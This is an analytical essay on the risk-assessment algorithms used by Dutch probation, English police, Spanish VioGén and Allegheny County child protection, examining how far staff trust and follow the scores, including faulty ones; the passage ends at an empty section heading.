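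In its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid gave a different figure, saying that about a quarter of cases were wrongly assessed because the formulas had been swapped. When a member of parliament asked State Secretary Van Bruggen about this figure, she answered with the 21% and the 6%, as Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026) records. Most likely somebody rounded 21% up, but the quarter could also refer to cases with at least one wrong category. That share must lie between 21% and 27%, depending on how far the two sets of errors overlap, but the inspectorate does not report it. Either way, the swap was not the only cause, since the calculation also covered the drug weight and the missing inputs.

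A bigger problem is that all of these figures are shares of a list that contains each possible combination of characteristics once, however rare it is in practice. Half of the entries describe someone with a severe mental illness, presumably far more than on any real caseload, which would exaggerate how often OxRec was too low. The swap, however, raised the estimates for people who had not been detained. If such people are more common among real clients than in the list, overestimates would be more common too. So the 21% shows that the faults were serious, but it doesn't establish that 21% of actual reports contained a wrong category, or even that most of the errors in those reports were underestimates.

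The comparison also leaves out the effect of applying weights tuned on Swedish prisoners to Dutch clients. Even the "correct" result in the simulation uses those weights, so it is correct only in that it matches what the developers intended. Nobody compared either version with what Dutch clients did after 2018.

### What staff heard about OxRec

In its training material, the probation service told staff that OxRec was there to support their judgement and that they could depart from its score, but also that it was reliable and they should take it seriously. In an internal training podcast, a speaker advised officers to use both the score and their own judgement, then said their judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. In its published case for OxRec, the service instead cites research in which professionals who combined their expertise with a tool could give better advice than those who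 relied on expertise alone, which does not imply that the expertise is worthless.

The podcast also discussed what to do when OxRec rates a risk as low but the officer thinks it is medium. The speaker suggested checking whether the percentage was only one or two points short of medium and adjusting the professional judgement accordingly. But in the simulation, the underestimates for general reoffending averaged almost five points. A man scored at 26% could easily have belonged at 31%, in the medium category. An officer who judged him medium risk would then have been right, but the advice would have encouraged her to change her mind.

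The inspectorate concluded that the service had not explained OxRec well enough for staff to recognise when its result was less reliable. Officers could not see the weights, so they could not tell which facts had raised a score. The inspectors did not test what officers knew, but they interviewed five of them. Some said that OxRec counted for as much as their own assessment and sometimes settled the matter when they were in doubt. They also felt that it left them with less to think through and justify. Others stressed that they still had to give full reasons and could depart from the score.

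The written report describes a *risk* that staff accept the result too readily. Arjen Schmidt, one of the inspectors, went further in a news report by the broadcaster NOS, reposted by Waarmaarraar as *Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend door reclassering*. He said the inspectors thought staff relied on OxRec too much. Five interviews and a podcast make this plausible but are weak evidence about a whole profession.

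Officers' final judgements matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases, but this does not establish how much they relied on the score, because an officer who reached the same conclusion independently would also count as a match. Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history influenced the final judgement most, and that OxRec mattered most for violence, though they did not consider it decisive overall.

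The inspectorate did not examine how often officers, prosecutors or judges adopted a wrong score. Multiplying 78% by 21% would not give the share of reports that repeated a wrong category, because the 21% is not a share of real reports and officers may have agreed with OxRec less often when it was wrong.

### The replies, and the pause

The service accepted the criticism. Speaking for all three probation organisations, Jessica Westerik, a director of Reclassering Nederland, called the findings confronting and valuable, according to ANP's *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V*.

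 The organisations paused OxRec on the day the report came out.

The probation service had rejected an earlier warning from Gijs van Dijck, a Dutch professor, who argued in 2020 that the neighbourhood score could act as a stand-in for ethnicity. The service replied that OxRec did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average. The inspectorate countered that if the neighbourhood score makes so little difference, it probably does not improve the predictions enough to justify the risk of discrimination. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), Van Bruggen answered that neighbourhood, income and education do correlate with reoffending, and that the service will remove an input only if it leads to an unjustified distinction. She also knew of no case in which an algorithm's estimate had demonstrably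 led to an unjustly heavier sentence, but this is weak reassurance because the government also maintains that nobody can reconstruct how the errors affected officers' advice.

The government wants officers to use OxRec again. State Secretary Rutte, Van Bruggen's predecessor, argued in Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) that such tools make advice more efficient and consistent and can prevent errors of reasoning. He described OxRec as a "mirror" that officers hold up to their own judgement. Consistency alone is a weak argument, since the faulty software was consistent too. The mirror argument is stronger, because officers often never learn whether the people they assessed reoffended and so have little chance to correct their own habits. A score based on many similar people could make up for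 some of that, but it would have to be accurate, and the same lack of feedback made it hard for officers to notice that this one was not.

The inspectors had told the probation organisations about their first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but did not pause OxRec until 12 February 2026. Van Bruggen said the service had needed the time to prepare new working arrangements for a large number of staff. At the usual rate, officers would have used OxRec about 25,000 times in those seven months.

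During the pause, officers assess risk without OxRec, and a second reader or a colleague checks their work. The service intends to verify all of the software before officers use it again, and Van Bruggen promised parliament an update in autumn 2026. As of early October 2026, there appears to have been no announcement that officers have resumed using OxRec.

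## Where do officers get their beliefs about a tool?

A Dutch probation officer could form a high opinion of OxRec before she had filled it in. Her employer required it, researchers had tested it on Dutch cases, and a speaker in a training podcast had compared officers' own judgement to tossing a coin. But she could not learn from any of this how well the software in front of her worked on the people she was about to assess.

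*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* summarises Hoff and Bashir's (2015) division of trust in automation into three layers. *Dispositional* trust is a person's general tendency to trust automated systems. *Situational* trust depends on the setting and on the person's state at the time. *Learned* trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system, and it forms partly before use and partly during it.

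Workload, risk, task difficulty, self-confidence, expertise and mood all affect situational trust, according to *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024), so the same officer may trust the same score more on one day than another. An officer's role seems to matter too. People who build tools for public agencies told Veale and colleagues that police helicopter pilots and police motorcyclists regarded algorithms quite differently.

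An officer's disposition and mood carry no information about the tool, so only her learned trust can follow its quality. But *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024) explains that the learned trust she forms before first use comes from experience with similar systems, the brand's reputation and knowledge of the technology. She may be right about all of these and still know little about how the score performs in her office, so she can easily form an assumption at this stage that does not hold there.

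### What officers hear before they use a score

Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner point out in *Computer says no* (2021) that people who use a decision aid at work seldom have a say in whether their employer adopts it, though they often remain responsible for the decisions. When a tool is adopted, an officer can infer that somebody senior thought it worth trying. She may also assume that somebody checked it on local cases, but that is much less certain.

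In British policing, local experiments and a push for innovation seem to have led forces to adopt algorithmic tools, sometimes with government money. *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency* (Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, 2023), citing a House of Lords inquiry, reports that forces abandoned most of these tools soon after trying them, usually without giving a formal reason. Several forces adopted PredPol, a program that predicts where and when crime will occur, then distanced themselves from it after unsuccessful trials and public controversy. In such cases, the force tested the tool by adopting it, so an officer who took adoption as proof of earlier testing would have been mistaken.

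Managers can also praise a tool for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Adensamer and colleagues describe research by Angèle Christin on criminal justice and web journalism, in which managers emphasised that their new systems were effective and their organisations up to date, while staff avoided the systems as much as they could.

A trainer's praise for a tool is good evidence of what the employer wants officers to do, but it is evidence about the tool only if the trainer knows something about how it performed. If the trainer explains which people the developers tested it on and which facts it leaves out, officers can compare that information with their own caseload. When a manager's email, a training session and the supplier's brochure all repeat a claim from the same validation study, together they give an officer only one piece of evidence.

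A developer's accuracy figure is better evidence if it comes from comparing predictions with outcomes, but it applies only to the cases, outcome and software version tested. An officer also needs to know what the test compared. Suppose a developer reports that a new score matches officers' old manual ratings 85% of the time. That shows the score would largely reproduce existing practice. To find out whether it predicts offending any better, the developer would have to compare both the score and the manual ratings with what people later did.

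### Seven heavy users in an English police force

In *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) asked officers at a mid-sized English police force about a risk score the force had used since 2016. After budget cuts, the force had to be more selective and wanted to set priorities by offender instead of by type of crime. Marciniak interviewed seven people in 2018, for about an hour each, while they demonstrated the software.

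The software calculates the score by multiplying two numbers. The first is the risk of reoffending, which comes from a decision tree, a method that sorts people into groups using a series of questions about them. The developers fitted the tree to two years of data on prolific offenders. It uses the time since the last offence, the number of offences and the average time between them. The second number is a harm score, which adds up the values assigned to each crime over a person's criminal career, such as 100 for murder and 40 for burglary.

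The result ranks people, but it is not a probability. Suppose one man has a 10% risk and past offences that add up to 400, while another has a 40% risk and past offences that add up to 100. Both score 40, although the second is four times as likely to reoffend. Officers can see the risk and the offence total separately, but someone who looked only at the combined score could easily misread it. The force also applied the tree to every suspect and convicted offender in its database, although the developers had fitted it to prolific offenders. Marciniak did not test the score's accuracy, so the effect of using it on this wider group is unknown.

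The interviewees gave several reasons for believing in the score. They contrasted its objectivity with the flaws of human judgement, and a chief inspector described it as "putting a little bit of science into that". They also recalled correct predictions, usually ones that had surprised them. These stories show that the score can find somebody the officers had overlooked, but not how often it does so, because a surprising score that turns out to be wrong is much less memorable.

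Interviewees also mentioned similar scores elsewhere, including the Offender Group Reconviction Scale and the Cambridge Crime Harm Index. Neither is strong evidence for this force's tool. The first is a different formula with its own data, and the second uses sentencing guidelines to weigh offences by harm and does not predict reoffending. Marciniak adds that organisations often adopt a technology because imitating an authoritative body gives them legitimacy. If four forces copy a fifth, their adoption reflects at most one assessment of the tool. Of the five other British and American tools he lists for scoring individuals, only London's Gangs Violence Matrix was still in operation when he wrote.

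Interviewees knew only in general terms how the force calculated the score, although the platform included a spreadsheet that explained the calculation. Their trust depended more on whether a score looked plausible and whether they could trace it to the case files.

They did use those files. One woman appeared on the "most wanted" list because police had arrested her and more than 20 other people in a murder inquiry, although they had not charged her. The score was supposed to count only convictions and cases awaiting a court's decision, so the arrest should not have raised it. The chief inspector did not recognise her as a priority, checked the records and removed her from the list. In another case, officers had attended a domestic incident between two brothers without recognising the danger. A high score led a colleague to check the history of the brother who had made a threat, and the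 police put stronger safeguards in place.

These accounts show that an officer can believe in a score and still check it, but they are a poor guide to what most officers do. All seven interviewees came from a list of "power users", who were either early adopters who had given the developers feedback or people who used the software unusually often. One of the seven was the manager coordinating the software's adoption, who had introduced the others. Marciniak warns that the interviewees had probably embraced the tool more enthusiastically than their colleagues. He also relied on what they told him about their decisions and did not observe the meetings where they made them.

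### Following a score because it is easier to defend

The chief inspector also worried about missing a warning. He imagined that after a serious incident, somebody would find a high score and ask, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" Before the force had the score, an officer might have missed the same danger in a pile of files, but nobody could have pointed to a number on her screen.

An officer has a reason to act on a high score whether or not she believes it. If she visits a man and nothing happens, she has only lost some time, but if she ignores the score and he attacks someone, she may have to explain herself to her managers. When she follows the score, that is then evidence of how she expects the force to assign blame, though a colleague who sees her do it may wrongly conclude that she has found the score accurate.

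Despite this fear, officers did not follow every score. The chief inspector was comfortable taking no action on a high score if his team had reviewed the case and decided that the score reflected old offences. A record showing that they had considered the score could protect them as well as following it would. Marciniak found that in meetings about how to use staff, officers had to justify going against the score, especially if they ignored it.

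Officers probably feel less pressure to follow low scores. An officer who treats a low-scored man as dangerous may waste time, but she is unlikely to face an inquiry for it. Fear of blame could therefore make officers too ready to follow high scores and to raise low ones, even if they trusted both equally.

### When the score agrees with the officer

Officers in Marciniak's study often already knew the people at the top of the list, so the score confirmed what they thought. *Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested whether such agreement affects trust, using an online survey sent to about 400 Dutch police officers in four local departments. It analysed answers from 124 who completed at least one scenario.

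The scenarios described a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer had to help close off the area and choose between two locations. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one location. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which location police would usually favour. In the robbery, for example, they would favour the location near the motorway because, they said, such robbers almost always escape in fast cars. The researchers randomly varied whether the system recommended the favoured location and whether it explained its choice.

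Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. The average ratings from the 294 completed scenarios were:

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation fits usual police judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Recommendation goes against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Agreement raised trust by about 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Explanations raised it by about 0.13 points, but the interval ran from −0.13 to 0.40, so the experiment could not distinguish a small benefit from none. The explanations were short, such as a statement that robbers often flee by motorway, and other kinds might work differently. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025), a later paper by two of the researchers and a colleague, proposes a model in which explanations are one of several influences on reliance, along with the person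 and the task.

Officers' trust scores were well above the midpoint of 4 even for recommendations that contradicted their judgement, so Selten and colleagues overstate their finding when they write that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought. Among officers who received no explanation, those whose recommendation fitted police judgement also had more general trust in technology than those whose recommendation did not. The researchers thought the recommendations themselves might have caused this difference, and considered it too small to matter much. But agreement with police judgement appeared to have its largest effect in this same comparison.

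An officer can reasonably trust a tool more when it agrees with her. If she is usually right, a tool that keeps contradicting her is probably wrong quite often. How much its agreement should reassure her depends on whether it has information she lacks.

Suppose an officer judges 100 men to be high risk, and a thorough investigation would confirm 70 of those judgements. A tool that uses separate information also rates as high risk 60 of the 70 men she judged correctly and 10 of the 30 she judged incorrectly. She is right about 60 of the 70 men they both rate as high risk, or 86%, compared with 70% of all the men she judged, so a matching rating gives her good reason to be more confident.

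Now suppose the tool uses the same police records that she has read. Most of her mistakes come from misleading entries, such as an arrest recorded against the wrong man, and the tool makes the same mistakes. It still agrees with her in 60 of the cases she gets right, but also in 25 of those she gets wrong. She is therefore right in 60 of the 85 cases where they agree, or 71%, which is hardly better than the 70% she managed alone. Yet they agree more often than before, and the tool may seem more impressive.

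The English force's score was based on police files, so its agreement with officers who knew those files was closer to the second case. A tool with its own information is most useful when it disagrees with the officer. In the first case, the officer is right only 10 of the 30 times the tool contradicts her. If she trusts it less because of those disagreements, she loses much of its benefit.

### Why experience corrects these beliefs slowly

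Dynamic learned trust could in principle correct a false first impression, most easily when people get many quick results. In the experiment reported in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), an automated aid gave 75 people recommendations as they tried to recognise images they had seen earlier, and they could adjust their trust in it over 40 rounds. Their trust changed more after the aid failed than after it succeeded.

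A probation officer may wait a year to learn one client's outcome, and a few outcomes are weak evidence of whether a score is accurate. Suppose ten of her clients have a score of 30%, but the true risk for such people in her area is only 15%. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that exactly two of them are arrested is about 28%, compared with about 23% if the score were right. Seeing two arrests would therefore leave her almost as unsure as before. Many officers will also have changed posts or handed over the case before the year is up.

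An officer's response to a score can hide whether the score was right. Suppose a tool gives each of 50 women a 20% chance of being attacked again within a year, police visit them all, and five are attacked. The tool may have been right and the visits prevented five of the ten expected attacks, or the risk may have been 10% all along and the visits prevented none. An officer who believes in the tool can read the result as a success for both the tool and her own work, and she will find nothing in her records to disprove it.

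An officer is likely to notice a tool's failures most when people with low scores go on to do serious harm. Some will do so even if the scores are accurate. In the federal study of the PCRA, 12% of people in the low/moderate category had a new arrest within a year. One such arrest isn't evidence of a fault in the tool, but the officer may start to distrust every low score if failures affect her trust as strongly as they did in the image experiment. If the tool exaggerates risk, she is less likely to notice, because she may credit her own visits when the harm doesn't happen.

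Officers get quick feedback on whether the records are accurate. The chief inspector could discover within minutes that a murder inquiry had wrongly raised a woman's score. He could learn from such checks which entries to distrust, but not whether people with correct files and high scores went on to offend as often as the tool predicted.

### From belief to reliance

Someone with a false belief about a tool may not act on that belief. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, note that even in aviation it is still unclear how closely people's stated trust in automation matches their use of it.

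The Dutch escape-route experiment is among the closest evidence on police. Selten and colleagues asked officers whether they trusted that the system had used correct and complete information, and recorded whether they then chose the location it recommended. Each extra point of trust went with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation. For an officer who would otherwise follow it half the time, one extra point would mean following it about 56% of the time. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from about 1% to 62% higher odds. Officers trusted the system more when its recommendation matched their own judgment, but on the central estimates, that extra trust would raise the share following it only from 50% to about 52%.

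Even that link may not be causal. The researchers randomly assigned the recommendations, but not how much officers trusted them. An officer who already preferred the location near the motorway would tend to trust advice to go there, and would probably have gone there anyway. The scenarios also had no known correct answer, so we can't judge whether officers were right to follow the system.

Mehrotra and colleagues measured both stated trust and whether people followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice, but their police participants were 12 retired officers. A more direct test would ask serving officers where they think a score was developed, whom it was tested on and what "high" means, and then record whether those with false beliefs follow it more often. The studies described here do not do this. The claim that assumptions that do not hold where officers work change what they do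 is an inference from evidence that officers form beliefs from indirect signs and that trust and reliance tend to go together. The inference is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown, and an officer may follow a score out of fear of blame without holding any false belief about it.

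## Do officers follow scores that are wrong?

Researchers can tell whether officers follow wrong scores only if they know which scores were wrong, and they seldom do. The escape-route scenarios that Selten and colleagues gave Dutch police had no correct answer, and nobody has established how many real probation reports repeated a wrong OxRec category. Agencies more often publish an acceptance rate, the share of all scores that officers leave unchanged. A 95% acceptance rate does not by itself show blind trust, because officers ought to accept about that many scores if 95% of them are sound.

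### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Suppose two offices each produce 1,000 scores, of which 900 are sound and 100 are faulty. Officers in both offices accept 950.

| | Office A, sound scores | Office A, faulty scores | Office B, sound scores | Office B, faulty scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 890 | 60 | 855 | 95 |
| Set aside | 10 | 40 | 45 | 5 |

Officers in offices A and B follow the same share of scores overall, 95%, but differ in which ones they follow. In office A, they follow 99% of the sound scores and 60% of the faulty ones. In office B, they follow 95% of both, which is no better than choosing at random which scores to reject. Office A has 60 cases of over-reliance (following a faulty score) and 10 of under-reliance (rejecting a sound one), while office B has 95 and 45.

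An acceptance rate does set a limit on how well officers can be doing, provided someone knows how many scores were faulty. Each office set aside 50 scores. Even if all 50 had been faulty, the other 50 faulty scores would have gone through. So if 10% of scores are misestimated and officers override 5%, they have accepted at least half of the misestimated ones. In general, if m is the share of scores that are misestimated and o is the share that officers override, then:

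share of misestimated scores accepted ≥ 1 − o/m

If 20% of the scores were misestimated and officers overrode 5% of all scores, they accepted at least 75% of the misestimated ones. If 5% or fewer were misestimated, that minimum falls to zero, because the overrides could have caught every one. The actual share could be as high as 100%, if officers overrode only sound scores.

Agreement between scores and officers' decisions, such as the 78% match between OxRec and officers' final judgements, does not prove that the scores influenced the officers. Researchers also need to know what officers decide when they have no score.

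### Why one bad outcome does not prove a score wrong

If an 8% risk score is correct, about 8 in 100 women who receive it will be attacked again, so one such attack does not show that the score was wrong.

Suppose 1,000 women have a score of 8%. The score is correct for 950 of them, but the other 50 have an actual risk of 30%. About 76 women in the first group and 15 in the second will be attacked. Of these 91 victims, 15 (16%) had a score that was too low, compared with 5% of all the women. An attack therefore makes it more likely that the score was too low, but five in six victims had correct scores.

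A single case can still reveal a mistake, whatever happened afterwards, if the score left out strong evidence that the officer had at the time.

### How VioGén scores a case

Police in Spain, except in Catalonia and the Basque Country, have used VioGén since 2007 to assess the risk of violence against women by partners and former partners. The Interior Ministry's book on the system, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), describes a web application that police share with courts, prosecutors, prisons and social services.

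When a woman reports an assault, an officer goes through a form with her and marks each risk indicator as present or not present. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas carried out without access to the system's data, reports that the version introduced in March 2019 had 35 indicators. The software adds up the weights of the indicators that are present and converts the total into one of five levels: negligible (officially "unappreciated"), low, medium, high or extreme. The level determines her protection and how soon police reassess her, which is within 72 hours at the extreme level and every 60 days at the low level. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) explains that officers check on her discreetly from time to time at the lowest levels and may guard her house or track the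 man at the highest.

The developers of the previous version wanted the lowest cut-off to miss few women who would be attacked again, even if that meant many false alarms. They also wanted most serious cases to fall in the upper levels, and the number of women at each level to suit the resources available to protect them. A woman's level therefore depends partly on how many officers Spain can spare, so an officer who takes "low" to mean "safe" is giving the label a meaning its designers did not intend.

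### Where the 95% figure comes from

Spanish officials said police accept VioGén's scores about 95% of the time, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), The Star's reprint of a New York Times investigation. Eticas' audit gives the same figure, citing a 2014 doctoral thesis at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid by Jorge Zurita Bayona, who also collaborated on the ministry's book. The officials may have had newer data or may have been repeating the thesis.

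If they were repeating the 2014 figure, that officers accepted 95% of scores, it is older than the tool it now describes. The developers built version 4.0 of the form using cases reported in autumn 2015. Version 5.0, introduced in 2019, added a separate calculation of the risk of homicide, which can raise a woman's level automatically. A new platform, VioGén-2, has been in force since 30 June 2025 under Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which also rewrote the police protocol. By January 2025, when the ministry issued the instruction, police had carried out more than 7,115,000 assessments of over 831,500 women. Assuming that officers accept 95% of VioGén-2's scores because they accepted 95% in 2014 would mean applying the figure outside the context it came from.

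The 95% figure may also count cases in which officers disagreed with a level but could not change it. Eticas explains that under the 2019 version, officers could raise a level but not lower it. An officer who thought a level was too high had to leave it, and the statistics would count this as acceptance. If the same rule applied when Zurita Bayona did his research, 95% acceptance means that officers raised about 5% of the levels, and the bound applies only to scores that were too low. The same acceptance rate could then mean that officers left at least half of those scores uncorrected, if 10% of all scores were too low, or that they corrected every one, if only 3% were.

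Eticas infers from the 95% figure that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and are "delegating their agency" to the system. At one point its audit refers to 95% of police *officers*, but the figure is a share of assessments, so a few officers could have made most of the changes. Officers also influence the score before they see it. An officer who believes a woman is in danger may mark a doubtful indicator as present, find the resulting level reasonable and have no need to change it.

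The audit offers better evidence that officers sometimes have reason to doubt the result. Eticas interviewed 31 women who had gone through the system, recruited through an organisation for survivors, and over 80% described problems with the questionnaire. Some struggled to remember and explain what had happened because they had come to the police straight from a violent incident. One had an anxiety attack and went to hospital. An officer can see that a woman is too distressed to answer properly, but the software receives only "present" or "not present". The interviews do not show how often officers took this into account. Citing another researcher, Eticas also reports that officers relied more on the automatic score when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload, but it gives no figures.

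### Attacks and killings after a low score

About 8% of women at the negligible level and 14% of those at the low level reported further harm, according to Interior Ministry figures in The Star. These rates are at least in the right order. To judge how well the levels separate women, we would also need the rates at medium, high and extreme. We would also need to know how long a period the figures cover, because the share of women attacked again can only rise over time. Unreported attacks would not appear in the figures.

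Most repeat victims can come from the two lowest risk levels even if the score works well. At the end of 2021, VioGén had 69,469 active cases, of which about 31,500 were rated negligible risk and 29,000 low. If 8% of the negligible cases and 14% of the low cases led to further harm, that would be roughly 6,600 cases. The three higher levels had only about 8,900 cases, so even if half of those led to further harm, that would be fewer than 4,500.

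In a judicial review of 98 homicides, the New York Times found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women (56%) at negligible or low risk. Between 2015 and 2021, those two levels held 87% to 94% of active cases. If VioGén had assigned levels at random in those proportions, taking 90% as typical, about 88 of the 98 women would have been rated negligible or low. The actual figure of 55 suggests that the score did identify some of the women in the greatest danger.

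This comparison is rough. The shares describe all active cases at particular moments, while the 98 women were assessed at different stages, and perhaps in other years. Police also protect women at higher levels more closely. Where that protection saves lives, fewer women at those levels die, which makes the score look less accurate than it was.

An earlier count is less encouraging, because it gives no sign that the older version did better than chance at identifying women whose partners would kill them. AlgorithmWatch reports that, according to a leaked document from Spain's judicial council, 14 of the 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their aggressor had been rated at low or "non-specific" risk. That is 93%, and the two lowest levels held 94% of active cases at the end of 2015. Fifteen deaths are too few to settle the question.

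Homicide is also very hard to predict because it is rare. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment, or roughly 3 in every 10,000 women assessed. According to Eticas, the homicide scale added in 2019 correctly cleared 60% of the cases that did not end in a killing in its developers' study. At that rate, among 100,000 women, it would wrongly flag about 40,000, when only about 30 would be killed by their partners. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised VioGén since it began, argues that people should judge the system by how well it predicts new assaults, not homicides. A 2017 study by VioGén's own team put its AUC for repeat violence between 0.658 and 0.8.

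None of these counts shows that officers rely too much on the scores. A woman's death after a low score does not show that the probability was wrong, that the officer left the level unchanged, or that the officer had a good reason to raise it. To establish those things, someone would have to read the files and find out what the officer knew.

AlgorithmWatch describes a case that comes closer. In February 2018 a psychologist, Itziar P., reported her husband's threats to police in Castellón. She had recorded him saying "We will all end up dead and me in jail", and she said he had slapped their six-year-old daughter. The report rated her risk as low. Partly for that reason, a judge refused to stop him from seeing the children, and that September he killed both daughters. VioGén's forms did not assess the danger to children separately until the following year. The recorded threat was reason to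 worry about the children even at the time, and a low risk of another assault on their mother was poor evidence that they were safe.

Prison staff in Catalonia also rarely override RisCanvi, the tool they use to estimate risks such as violent reoffending. Spanish press reports in 2021 said that staff departed from its result in only about 3% of cases. Like VioGén's override rate, this figure doesn't separate sound scores from faulty ones. But if 10% of the results were wrong, staff would have accepted at least 70% of the wrong ones.

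### A fault that separated good scores from bad ones

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies workers on the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Because of a software fault, there was a record of both the score that workers saw and the score they should have seen, which researchers usually lack.

When someone calls to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the call, which sends a social worker to investigate. Since August 2016, call workers have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses public records on everyone connected with the call to estimate, for each child, the probability of another call and the probability that the authorities will place the child outside the home. It converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any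 child. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the calculation could miss a parent's criminal record or a family's earlier contact with the child welfare system. The researchers later recalculated the scores with the correct data and called a score misestimated if it differed from the recalculated one. This label does not measure whether the score correctly predicted what happened to the child. Fewer mismatches arose because information about the adults in a case, such as who the suspected perpetrator was, changed over time. Most displayed scores matched the recalculated ones or came close.

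The study compares decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool, with decisions up to December 2017. It covers 11,802 calls, after excluding those that the law required the county to investigate, those about families already under investigation and those without a score.

| Calls | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Deserved a mandatory flag, before the tool existed | 58% |
| Deserved a mandatory flag, after its introduction | 71% |
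| Displayed a mandatory flag | 66% |
| Displayed a mandatory flag in error | 57% |

Workers did not follow every score. They closed about a third of the calls with a mandatory flag, although each closure needed a supervisor's approval. They were also more likely to reject a flag that was there by mistake. They followed 66% of all mandatory flags, including the mistaken ones, so they must have followed correct flags somewhat more often than that, and more than 9 points more often than mistaken flags.

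But workers still screened in 57% of the calls with a mistaken flag. The study cannot show how many of these investigations happened only because of the fault. Workers screened in about 45% of calls overall, both before and after the tool arrived, and a call with a slightly exaggerated score may have deserved an investigation anyway.

Workers did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. Calls that deserved a mandatory flag were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score appeared, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. When scores were too high, there was no such clear pattern except at the top of the range.

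This asymmetry may not hold elsewhere. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. They tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

The investigations that followed support the Allegheny workers' choices. In the 11 to 15 range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This is reassuring but not independent proof, because a social worker's decision to offer services is also a human judgement, presumably influenced by some of the same records, and because nobody investigated the families whose calls the workers had closed.

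### What the call workers could see

Call workers may have corrected for wrong scores without being able to tell that the scores were wrong. They heard the call, which the tool did not use, and they could open the same administrative records the tool was supposed to draw from. When a query wrongly returned zero for a father's criminal record, the record itself was still on the worker's system. A worker could have read it and decided to investigate without suspecting a fault in the score.

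De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this access a key reason for the good results. They also point out that these workers had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the raw records. It is unclear whether workers who started later would do as well. The screen gave no reasons for the score. If it had listed the facts behind the score, workers might have noticed the zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped looking at the records. The researchers could not test any of these explanations because they had only past decisions to study.

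Among calls that deserved a mandatory flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% when the tool arrived, and the researchers attribute the rise to the tool. Yet after its arrival, these calls were about as likely to be investigated whether the displayed score was high or low. This is puzzling because, if the flag alone had caused the rise, the share for calls that wrongly lacked one should have stayed nearer 58%. Perhaps the tool led workers to pay more attention to the records in general, or perhaps there were too few badly underestimated calls to reveal a difference.

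The Allegheny fault was also unusually easy to catch, because the facts missing from the calculation were in the file. Many assumptions that don't hold in a new setting leave no such trace. If a score overstates risk because the police who supplied its original data made more arrests, the facts in the file and the arithmetic are still correct, so an officer who checks the records will find nothing wrong. OxRec had both kinds of fault. A client's file could reveal a psychosis that the score ignored, but not the swapped formulas.

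The study is good evidence that experienced staff who have time and their own access to the facts do not blindly follow a faulty score. It is much weaker evidence that they would notice that a score was built for a different population.

### Do people follow an algorithm more than a colleague?

People show *automation bias* when they follow an automated recommendation despite other information that should have raised doubts. They may miss a problem that the system did not flag, or act on a flag that was wrong. To show that the automation is responsible, an experiment has to compare automated advice with the same advice from a person, since people may be inclined to take advice from any source.

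*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and the two predictions were equivalent. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. A second experiment with 904 people and a third with 1,345 civil servants gave the same result. An officer who accepts 95% of a tool's scores might therefore accept just as many from a respected colleague, though these experiments did not use risk scores in police or probation work.

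The researchers also looked for *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about a person's group. They found it in the second experiment, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert, but not in the last one, which tested civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a national scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. If they are right, the result may reflect the timing more than how civil servants generally behave. An acceptance rate would not reveal selective adherence either, because two officers could each override 5% of scores even if one of them corrected only scores that were too harsh on people like herself.

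### A sound score can still change the decision

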